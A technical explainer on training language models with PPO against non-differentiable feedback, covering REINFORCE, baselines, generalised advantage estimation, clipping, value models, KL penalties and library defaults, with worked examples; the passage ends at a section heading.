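# Training language models with PPO on feedback that cannot be differentiated

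## What does it mean to train a text generator on feedback that cannot be differentiated?

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have used since 2019 to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. For a language model, the action is writing a text. The score comes from outside the model, either from a neural network that predicts human preferences, a formula that counts overlapping words, or a program such as a compiler.

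In most deep learning, the training program calculates how much a small change in each of a neural network's weights would change the error, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backwards from the error through each operation, so every operation along the way has to be differentiable. A compiler is not differentiable, because a program either compiles or doesn't, and it makes no sense to ask how much more it would compile if one weight went up by a millionth. Training on such feedback requires another way to get the gradient, and the method PPO uses is decades older than today's language models.

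### Tokens and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 whose vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these along the way gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x:

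π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts, and it writes an answer by sampling from that distribution one token at a time. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy, and "generator" is a plainer word for the same thing.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to adapt a generator. Somebody supplies a prompt x and a good answer w, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −Σ log π(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁), which is small when the generator π gives each token of w a high probability. The tokens are fixed in advance, so the loss varies smoothly with the weights and backpropagation can compute its gradient.

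In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized training a model to predict the next word of a correct example for two reasons. First, the model always continues a correct beginning in training, but in use it continues its own words, including its mistakes, so errors accumulate. Second, the loss grades one word at a time, though people judge a translation or a summary as a whole. A more basic limitation is that someone must already have a good answer. A hard programming problem may have a test suite but no solution to imitate.

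### Where backpropagation stops

In this kind of training, the generator writes an answer and an outside program scores it. The generator's weights determine the probabilities, a random draw picks tokens from them, and the program computes a score from the tokens. Backpropagation cannot carry a gradient from the score back to the weights, because neither the program nor the random draw can be differentiated.

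If the random numbers used to sample a token are held fixed and a weight changes just enough to move one token's probability from 0.3000 to 0.3001, the sampled token almost always stays the same and very rarely changes. The derivative of the output is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the points where the token changes. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, describe the path from the weights to the score as "blocked" by the sampled variable. When the variable is continuous, the sample can be written as a smooth function of the weights and some independent noise, and that function can be differentiated. *Storchastic* (2021) notes that this trick introduces bias when the variable is discrete.

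The scoring program's output also changes in jumps. Changing one character can turn a failed test into a pass, and a word-overlap score changes only when a match appears or disappears.

A reward model is an unusual source of feedback because it is itself a neural network, so one can differentiate its output with respect to its internal representation of the text. Gradients still can't reach the generator, because the text passes between the two networks as sampled tokens. Ranzato and colleagues tried replacing the single word fed into each next step with a weighted blend of the most probable words. Gradients then flowed through the whole sequence, though the loss was still computed word by word. This barely helped on translation, scoring 17.77 against 17.74 for supervised training, and gave slightly worse results on summarisation and image captions.

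### The score-function identity

The way out is to give up on differentiating the score of any particular text and to differentiate the *average* score instead. Write r(y) for the score of text y, and leave the prompt out of the notation. The average is J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over every possible text. The weights enter only through π(y), which is smooth. The score r(y) is a constant attached to the text: changing the weights changes how often the text turns up, and leaves its score alone. Hence

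∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute that sum. With 10,000 words and sentences of only ten words there are already 10⁴⁰ texts. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so π(y) ∇log π(y) can replace ∇π(y):

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the score-function identity. The gradient of the expected score equals the expectation of the score times the gradient of the log-probability. (The name invites confusion. Statisticians call ∇log π the "score function", and the term has nothing to do with the score that a compiler gives.)

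The right-hand side is an average over texts that the generator writes, so a batch of samples can estimate it. The training program samples some texts, has them scored, and computes the gradient of each text's log-probability by ordinary backpropagation. It then multiplies each gradient by the text's score and averages the results. Since the log of a product is a sum, each gradient splits into one term per token, and these are the same terms that supervised fine-tuning on that text would use. In effect, the generator is fine-tuned on its own output, with each text weighted by its score, and a negative score lowers the text's probability.

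The score enters this calculation only as a multiplier, so the method needs its value but not its derivative. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) includes simulators and other black boxes among the functions that the method can handle. The probability that the generator assigns to its output must be a smooth function of its weights, as it is in a neural network.

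Training on this kind of feedback makes the updates noisy. A single reward for a 300-token program does not show which tokens were responsible for it, so a passing program raises the probability of all 300, including the useless ones. This noise averages out only over many samples. The next section explains how PPO divides the credit among tokens and clips the resulting update.

### A generator with two outputs

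Let the generator write only A or B. A single adjustable number z, the logit, sets the probability of A at p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expected score is p r(A) + (1 − p) r(B), and since the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p),

dJ/dz = p(1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))

The identity gives the same answer from samples. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) derives the log-probability gradient for this kind of unit, which is 1 − p when the output is A and −p when it is B. Multiplying each gradient by its output's score and probability, then adding the two results, gives p(1 − p)(r(A) − r(B)).

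The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when A and B are equally likely and about 0.01 when A turns up once in a hundred tries. A good answer that the generator writes once in a hundred tries therefore has about 25 times less effect on the logit than one it writes half the time, and an answer it never writes has no effect.

Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE, Williams's name for the plain form of the method, to a network with random weights and could not get it to converge in a reasonable time. The random network was in effect choosing among about 10,000 words at each step, while one of their supervised models was choosing among about 50. Starting from a competent language model is almost necessary for this kind of training to work.

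### Baselines

Suppose A scores 11, B scores 10, and p is one half. The true gradient is 0.25, but a single sample gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 if it is A, or 10 × (−0.5) = −5 if it is B. Each update therefore strongly raises the probability of whichever output was sampled, and the small preference for A appears only in the difference between the sizes of these two estimates.

If we now subtract 10.5 from both scores, a sample of A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a sample of B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample gives the exact gradient. The noise disappears completely only because p is one half, but the reduction is large at other values of p too. At p = 0.9, where the true gradient is 0.09, subtracting the expected score of 10.9 cuts the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate from about 3.0 to 0.24.

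The number subtracted is a baseline, b. It leaves the expected gradient alone because probabilities always sum to one:

E[ b ∇log π(y) ] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(1) = 0

This requires that b not depend on the particular text whose score it is subtracted from. Not every such b helps, and a baseline of minus a thousand would greatly increase the variance. Williams's theorem holds for any independent baseline but gives no basis for choosing among them. The usual choice is an estimate of the expected score, which Schulman and colleagues say generally reduces variance substantially.

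In reinforcement learning, the advantage is how much better a choice did than the generator's average. Its simplest version is the score minus a baseline. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model or critic, which predicts the final return from an unfinished text. A simpler relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

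### Where the scores come from

A reward model is a network trained on human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four texts, then trained a network to predict the picks. The trained network could score any text. But human preferences are an unreliable ground truth. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

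Text metrics are fixed formulas that usually need a reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of the output's word sequences (up to four words long) that also occur in the reference, and penalizes short outputs. ROUGE-2 measures the share of the reference's word pairs that also occur in the output.

Symbolic checkers apply formal rules. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before, and the score can simply be 1 or 0. The subject matter alone doesn't determine which kind of score is used. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics with scores from a learned reward model rather than a symbolic checker.

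Training can improve a model's score on one measure of word overlap and worsen it on another. When Ranzato and colleagues trained a headline-generation model on ROUGE-2 with a variant of REINFORCE, its ROUGE-2 score rose from 13.01 to 16.22, but its BLEU score was 5.80, below the supervised model's 8.16.

### KL distance

Because scores are imperfect, it matters how far training has carried the generator from where it began. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model ρ:

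KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

KL distance is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference model writes A and B with probability 0.5 each, and training moves the generator to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL distance is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense. Because of this asymmetry, a generator that stops writing B is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, away from the reference model, but one that starts writing something the reference model gives probability zero is infinitely far away.

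Ziegler and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 to a KL distance of 8 nats from the reference model on continuations 24 tokens long. At that distance, a typical continuation from the trained generator is about e⁸, or 3,000, times as probable under that generator as under the reference model. PPO training commonly subtracts a multiple of this distance, called the KL penalty, from the reward.

### From reactor design to checkable answers

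Several groups derived the score-function estimator independently in the 1960s, and Mohamed and colleagues trace one derivation to work on stable nuclear reactors. Williams later applied the estimator to neural networks under the name REINFORCE.

In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards for whole texts. To avoid starting from a random model, they first trained with supervision, then used REINFORCE on the last two or three words of each sentence, and extended it a few words at a time until it covered the whole sentence. Compared with supervised training alone, this raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captioning.

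Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, but not on text. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language, training a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters against a reward model. The same general recipe led to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

More recently, developers have turned to answers that a program can check, mainly in code and mathematics. This approach is called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Lambert treats it as a separate stage of training, newer and less settled than learning from human preferences.

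Much of that newer work uses relatives of PPO, and a result obtained with one optimiser may not carry over to another. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value model and scores several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers pass or all fail, the advantages are zero and the scores contribute no gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the generator and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator's weights.

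## How does PPO turn one score into an update for every token?

PPO trains in rounds. In each round the generator writes a batch of texts, an outside source scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights a few times before it discards the batch and samples a new one. The steps run in this order:

1. The generator answers every prompt in the batch, and the program records the probability of each token it wrote.
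2. A reward model, text metric or symbolic checker scores each finished answer.
3. The program turns the score into one reward per token, which includes the KL penalty.
4. The value model predicts, before each token, how much reward is still to come.
5. The program combines the rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token.
6. The program updates the generator several times on the same batch, with clipping to keep the changes small.
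7. The program refits the value model to the rewards that arrived.

In practice steps 6 and 7 run together, because each gradient step can update both networks.

PPO treats each token as a separate action. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the next token. Each action changes the state only by adding that token to the text. The score arrives when the generator writes an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

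### The four networks

When the scorer is a learned reward model, each round involves four networks. PPO updates the generator and the value model, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen. Together, the four networks take up a lot of memory. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts. For their largest generator, with 6.9 billion parameters, they moved the reference and reward models out of GPU memory.

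A symbolic checker replaces the reward model. The other three networks stay, because the rest of the calculation uses only the score. In verl, an open-source training library, the reward model is now off by default and a function supplies the score instead, according to verl's *Config Explanation*. OpenRLHF is another such library, and its *RL Training Guide* gives a template for a function that takes a list of texts and returns 1.0 for each one that passes the user's check and 0.0 for the rest.

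The reference model is optional too, because PPO needs it only for the KL penalty. In verl, it is loaded only if the user asks for that penalty. If a checker provides the score and there is no penalty, PPO runs on two networks.

### From one score to a reward per token

The reward at token t is

Rₜ = −β log( π_old(yₜ) / ρ(yₜ) ), plus the score if t is the last token.

Here π_old is the generator as it stood when it wrote the batch, ρ is the reference model, and both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. (The next section explains why the penalty takes this form.)

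Suppose a three-token answer scores 1, and β is 0.05. The log ratios at the three tokens are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, which means that the generator gave the first and third tokens more probability than the reference model did, and the second token less. The rewards are then

- −0.05 × 0.2 = −0.01 for the first token,
- −0.05 × (−0.1) = 0.005 for the second,
- 1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.98 for the third.

Nearly all of the reward is still on the last token. If PPO used these numbers directly, it would treat the first token as slightly bad and the second as slightly good, regardless of whether the answer was right.

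### From rewards to advantages

The value model is what carries the late score back to the earlier tokens. Before each token it predicts Vₜ, the total reward still to come. Let the three predictions be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. After the last token there is nothing left to earn, so the value there is 0. The program then computes an error for each token:

δₜ = Rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

The error for a token is its reward plus γ times the prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but in language-model training γ is normally 1. The first token raised the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 and received a penalty of 0.01, so its error is 0.6 − 0.01 − 0.5 = 0.09.

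Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds each token's own error to the errors of all later tokens, with weights that shrink with distance:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. It is easiest to work backwards from the end, since Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the example gives

| Token | Reward | Value | Error δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
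| 1 | −0.01 | 0.5 | −0.01 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.371 ≈ 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.005 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.105 | 0.105 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.98 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.28 |

All three advantages are positive, because the answer turned out better than the value model had predicted at every point along the way.

The parameter λ controls how much the advantages depend on the value model's predictions. At λ = 0, each token's advantage is its own error. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the total reward from that token onwards minus the prediction Vₜ. In the example, the advantages at λ = 1 are 0.475, 0.385 and 0.28.

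The choice of λ matters more when the answer fails. If the same three tokens had scored 0, the third error would be −0.02 − 0.7 = −0.72, and the first two errors would be unchanged. With λ = 0, PPO would still reinforce the first two tokens and discourage only the third. That is right if the answer was going well until the third token ruined it, but wrong if the value model was too optimistic. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are about −0.460, −0.579 and −0.72, so PPO discourages all three tokens.

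*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analysed this trade-off. At λ = 1, the value model adds no bias, however inaccurate it is, but the estimates are noisy because they include everything that happened later. Lowering λ reduces the noise and adds bias only to the extent that the value model is wrong. Lowering γ adds bias even when the value model is perfect. In experiments on simulated robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

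The longer the text, the less the final score directly affects the early tokens. With λ = 0.95, an error 14 tokens later counts for about half as much as the token's own error, and one 52 tokens later for about 7%. In a 300-token program, the error at the final token reaches the first token with a weight of about two ten-millionths. The score therefore affects the early tokens almost entirely through the value model, which has to learn over many rounds which beginnings lead to good endings and adjust its predictions accordingly. A later section covers how well value models do this.

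### Clipped updates

Sampling and scoring a batch takes a lot of resources, so it makes sense to use each batch for several gradient steps. But after the first step, the generator is no longer the one that wrote the texts. In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues warn that taking many steps on the same samples with the plain policy gradient often makes destructively large changes to the policy.

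PPO corrects for the mismatch with a probability ratio at each token:

qₜ = π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

The numerator is the token's probability under the current generator, π, and the denominator is its probability under π_old, which the program recorded in step 1. A token that π_old chose 10% of the time and π would choose 20% of the time has a ratio of 2. Multiplying its advantage by 2 compensates for the token appearing half as often in the sample as it would under π. This correction is exact for the choice of a single token after a given beginning. But it ignores that π would also have written different beginnings, so it is reliable only while π stays close to π_old.

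The ratio divides a token's probability under the current generator by its probability under the generator as it was at the start of the round. The KL penalty instead compares the generator with the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training. The generator can therefore change very little in each round and still end up far from the reference model.

To keep π near π_old, PPO maximises the clipped objective, which is the average over all tokens in the batch of

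min( qₜAₜ, clip(qₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

With ε = 0.2, the clip function leaves ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged, raises lower ratios to 0.8, and reduces higher ratios to 1.2. The effect of the min then depends on the sign of the advantage.

*If the advantage is positive*, the objective rises as the token becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above 1.2 the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. Suppose a few updates have raised the ratio of the second example token to 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.371 = 0.482 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.371 = 0.445. The minimum is 0.445, which does not change when the weights change slightly, so the gradient from this token is zero. If the ratio had instead fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term would be 0.260 and the clipped term 0.297. The minimum would be the unclipped term, and its gradient would push the probability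 back up.

*If the advantage is negative*, PPO pushes the token's probability down, and the objective stops improving once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping has no effect above 1.2. For example, the second token in the failed version of the answer had an advantage of −0.579. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is −0.753 and the clipped term is −0.695. The objective uses the smaller value, −0.753, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

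Because PPO takes the min of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved far enough in the direction given by the sign of its advantage. The clipped term alone would be flat on both sides of the clipping range, so a token whose probability had moved too far in the wrong direction would have no gradient to correct it and could stay there.

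On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradient for each token is the ordinary policy gradient, Aₜ∇log π(yₜ). If the program makes only one update per batch, PPO reduces to the policy gradient method with a learned baseline.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio past 1.2 but does not prevent the move, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. One large step can take a token's ratio from 1.1 to 1.4. The token then has no gradient to bring the ratio back, and updates meant for other tokens can push it further because all tokens share the same weights. Hugging Face's TRL documentation, *PPO Trainer*, tells users to watch the average ratio during training. It should stay near 1, and a value such as 2 or 0.1 means the updates are too drastic.

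The limit is also relative, so a rare token can gain much less probability per round than a common one. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping starts, but one with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. At that rate, the rare token needs about 34 rounds to reach 0.5, even if it is sampled and scores well in every round. A token that starts above 0.84 never reaches the upper limit, since no probability can exceed 1. OpenRLHF lets users set the upper and lower limits separately.

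When a token's advantage is negative, PPO's ordinary clipping sets no lower limit on the objective as the token's probability ratio rises. If the ratio reaches 10, the token's weight in the gradient is ten times what it was at the start, and that one token can dominate an update. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* describes a fix called dual-clip, which stops the objective from falling below 3 times the advantage. However, a token with a negative advantage whose probability has more than tripled then gets no correction from that batch.

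Zhu and colleagues point out that clipping also biases the gradient estimate, because it discards the contributions of some tokens and keeps those of others. The justification for using it comes from experiments.

### The original clipping experiments

Schulman and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks. They trained small networks for a million time steps on each task, with three random seeds, and rescaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1.

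| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |

The KL penalties in this table measure the distance from π_old, so they are alternatives to clipping and differ from the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The score without clipping is negative largely because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, where training made the policy much worse than random.

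These results are good evidence that some limit is necessary on these tasks, and modest evidence that clipping is the best one. It is less clear how well they apply to text. The robot experiments used batches of 2,048 time steps, split each batch into groups of 64, and went through it ten times, for 320 updates before collecting new data. Huang and colleagues made four updates per batch. A generator has much less opportunity to move far from π_old in four updates than in 320, so clipping probably matters less in language-model training than the table suggests.

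### Refitting the value model

The value model learns by ordinary regression. Its loss at each token is

(Vₜ − Vₜ^target)²

The value model's usual training target is its old prediction plus the advantage, which gives 0.942, 0.971 and 0.98 in the example. After this update, the value model should predict a higher reward for similar beginnings, so a success will produce smaller advantages. As training goes on, PPO stops reinforcing answers that have become routine.

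If the generator and the value model share weights, the program has to combine their objectives. It multiplies the value loss by a coefficient c₁ so that this loss doesn't outweigh the other terms. Schulman and colleagues also allow for an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. In verl, the bonus now has a default weight of zero.

Many implementations also clip the value model. They compute the loss twice, once with the new prediction and once with the new prediction clipped to within a set distance of the old one, and use the larger loss. With a distance of 0.2, once the first prediction in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its token stops contributing to the value model's update, even though the target is 0.942.

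The limit of 0.2 is in units of reward, which makes it hard to reuse across tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest reward model's scores on validation data ranged from about −5.5 to 8.3, so 0.2 was about 1.4% of the range, compared with 20% for a checker that returns 0 or 1.

### Settings and details that matter

Huang and colleagues published a full list of settings, most of which they took from earlier OpenAI work. They trained on a million generated summaries in batches of 512, which makes about 1,950 rounds. They had 116,722 prompts, so each one came up eight or nine times. In each round they went through the batch four times, making one update per pass. The clip range was 0.2 for both the generator and the value model, the value coefficient was 0.1, β was 0.05, γ was 1, and λ was 0.95. The learning rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and fell steadily. The generator sampled at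 a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more probable.

Their list also covers a number of details that PPO's formulas leave open, and four of these can make a large difference.

Huang and colleagues trained without dropout, as Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019. Dropout is a common technique that switches off a random part of a network on each training pass. It makes the same generator give the same token a slightly different probability each time, so the ratio is no longer 1 on the first update, and the KL penalty picks up random noise.

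A similar problem arises in current systems, which often sample texts with one program, built for speed, and train with another. According to OpenRLHF, the two programs do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they can compute different probabilities for the same token in the same network. OpenRLHF can correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, which it keeps between 0.5 and 5 by default.

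The value model, which has to score unfinished texts, can start as a copy of the reward model, which has already learned something about which texts are good. Huang and colleagues say this can greatly improve the first updates to the generator. But reward-model training corrects the output only at the end-of-text token, and at other tokens the outputs were almost always negative. In one example they ran from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the last, with jumps of more than 1 between neighbouring tokens. A fresh copy would therefore produce large, meaningless errors δ until training on unfinished texts smooths them out.

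When a checker provides the score, there is no reward model to copy, so the value model has to start from something else, such as the generator's weights with a new output layer. Its first predictions are then close to arbitrary. Both verl and OpenRLHF can train the value model alone for a while before updating the generator.

The reward model was trained only on its score at the end-of-text token, so its score is meaningless for a text without one. Huang and colleagues generated 53 tokens for each summary, cut the text off at the first end-of-text token, and gave a score of −1 if there wasn't one. This also discourages long summaries.

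The fixed score of −1 works only if the generator could score higher by finishing. Huang and colleagues had shifted their reward model so that human-written summaries averaged 0, which puts −1 below average. But a finished summary could still score much lower. One from a model that had only supervised training scored −3.4 under the largest reward model, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher on that prompt.

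Before updating the generator, the program **whitens the advantages** by subtracting the batch's average from each one and dividing by the standard deviation. The size of the updates then doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the same learning rate can work for both a checker that returns 0 or 1 and a reward model whose scores run from −5 to 8.

Subtracting the average can also change an advantage's sign. If the three example tokens were the entire batch, whitening would turn their advantages of 0.442, 0.371 and 0.28 into about 1.17, 0.10 and −1.27. PPO would then make the final token of a successful answer less likely, only because its advantage was smaller than the others. In a real batch with thousands of tokens, the average is usually much closer to zero, so the effect is milder, but a positive whitened advantage still means that a token did better relative to its prediction than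 the average token in the batch.

Huang and colleagues also tried whitening the rewards, which meant dividing them by their standard deviation while keeping the average the same. They treat this step as optional, and it made the summaries shorter.

### What current libraries keep

TRL's PPO code is based directly on Huang and colleagues' work and keeps nearly all of their settings. The other two libraries share the clip range but few other PPO-specific settings.

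| Default | Huang and colleagues | Hugging Face (TRL) | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| KL weight β in the reward | 0.05 | 0.05 | off | 0.01 |

TRL keeps the limit of 53 tokens per answer, which comes from the length of the Reddit summaries and would cut off almost any program or mathematical solution. It has changed the penalty for unfinished answers, which is off by default, though Hugging Face recommends it. When the penalty is on, TRL subtracts it from the score instead of replacing the score with −1. This prevents the penalty from raising a score that was already below −1, but it relies on a score that the reward model never learned to produce properly for unfinished text. TRL now lists PPO as an experimental feature.

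The move to λ = 1 in verl and OpenRLHF suits the longer answers that people now train on. At λ = 1, the final score reaches the first token at full weight however long the text is, and a poor value model adds noise but no bias. However, PPO no longer distinguishes tokens by their immediate effect on the value model's prediction. With no KL penalty, a token's advantage is the final score minus the prediction at that point, so if the value model predicts the same number throughout, every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

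verl also goes through each batch only once by default, where Huang and colleagues went through it four times. The number of updates is the same, because verl splits its batch of 1,024 prompts into groups of 256 and makes one update for each. Clipping still has something to do, since the later groups meet a generator that the earlier ones have already changed, but no text counts twice.

Anyone who compares two PPO results therefore has to check the settings as well as the algorithm's name. Two libraries can run "PPO" on the same task with different values of λ, different treatment of unfinished texts, and a KL penalty in only one. Zhu and colleagues list the number of settings that need careful tuning as one of PPO's disadvantages.

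## What does the KL penalty do, and how is it computed?

Clipping limits how much the generator changes in each round, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty grows with the generator's total distance from the reference model.

### The best generator under the penalty

With the penalty, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL distance:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

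As before, π is the generator, ρ the reference model and r(y) the score of text y. The generator that maximises J has a simple formula:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

To get π\*, multiply each text's reference probability by exp(score/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one.

To see why this is the maximum, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the score, which gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/ρ(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

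J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. A KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π\*. This result is much older than language models, and Zhang (2026) calls it classical in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*.

At the maximum, the score minus the penalty is the same for every text, namely β log Z. Training makes a high-scoring text more probable until its penalty cancels its extra score. No text then has an advantage over any other, so the average gradient is zero.

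### Three outputs and three values of β

Suppose the reference model can write only A, B or C, with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the scores are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the weights before normalizing are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, 0.099 × e¹ = 0.269 and 0.001 × e³ = 0.020. They add up to 1.189, so C's new probability is 0.020/1.189, or about 2%.

| Output | Score | Reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.3 |
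|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 89.0% | 75.7% | 3.5% |
| B | 1 | 9.9% | 10.8% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| C | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 85.7% |

At β = 1, the best generator is only 0.10 nats from the reference model, and its average score is 0.28. At β = 0.3, it is 5.7 nats away and averages 2.68. Most of the change happens in a narrow range. As β falls from 0.46 to 0.43, the most probable output changes from A to B and then to C.

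Only the ratio of score to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect on the best generator as halving β. This makes it hard to reuse a value of β with a different source of feedback. With a checker that returns 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, the probability of each passing answer relative to each failing one is multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the reference model passed once in a million tries, the best generator would pass 99.8% of the time. It would also write the passing answers in the same proportions as the reference model does, because they all have the same score.

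PPO may never reach this optimum, because it must sample C before it can reinforce C, and the reference model writes C once in a thousand tries. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall for a small GPT-2 that they trained with PPO to write positive text. They estimated the best possible score by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(score/β). After two million training continuations, PPO was still well below the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at modest KL distances, because at larger distances too few of the reference model's samples resemble what the best generator would write.

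The example also shows why limiting the change in each round doesn't limit the total change. Suppose each round used β = 1 but measured the penalty relative to the previous generator, and training reached the optimum every time. C's probability would be 1.7% after one round, 20% after two and 74% after three. After k rounds the result is the same as a single round with β/k, so the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps weakening. Zhang's method measures the penalty relative to the generator that wrote the data, to keep training stable when that generator is several updates out of date.

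### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(score/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. If the score is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then exp(score) is that probability, and π\* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training fits the generator to the posterior as closely as it can, a method called variational inference.

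Korbak and colleagues argue that training with a KL penalty succeeds because it approximates a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. Without the penalty, if one text has the highest score, the generator that maximises the average score writes that text every time, even if the score is a perfect measure of quality and the generator has tried every possible text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that a language model should keep a spread of outputs, partly because the spread shows how uncertain the model is. They also point out that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty tends to degrade text, while some methods that minimise a KL distance to a target without reinforcement learning work well.

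The equivalence is a mathematical identity, and the Bayesian description is useful because it separates two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the target. If the score is wrong, the posterior is wrong too, and a better optimiser only brings the model closer to it. But calling exp(score/β) "evidence" is questionable when the score is not a log-probability, as with ROUGE. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β. The Bayesian view also doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments with human feedback, the average score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance.

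The collapse argument is weaker for symbolic checkers. When many programs pass all the tests, any mixture of them has the highest possible average score, so the generator can maximise its score without collapsing to a single program. Collapse also may not matter to someone who needs only one working program.

### Why Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty

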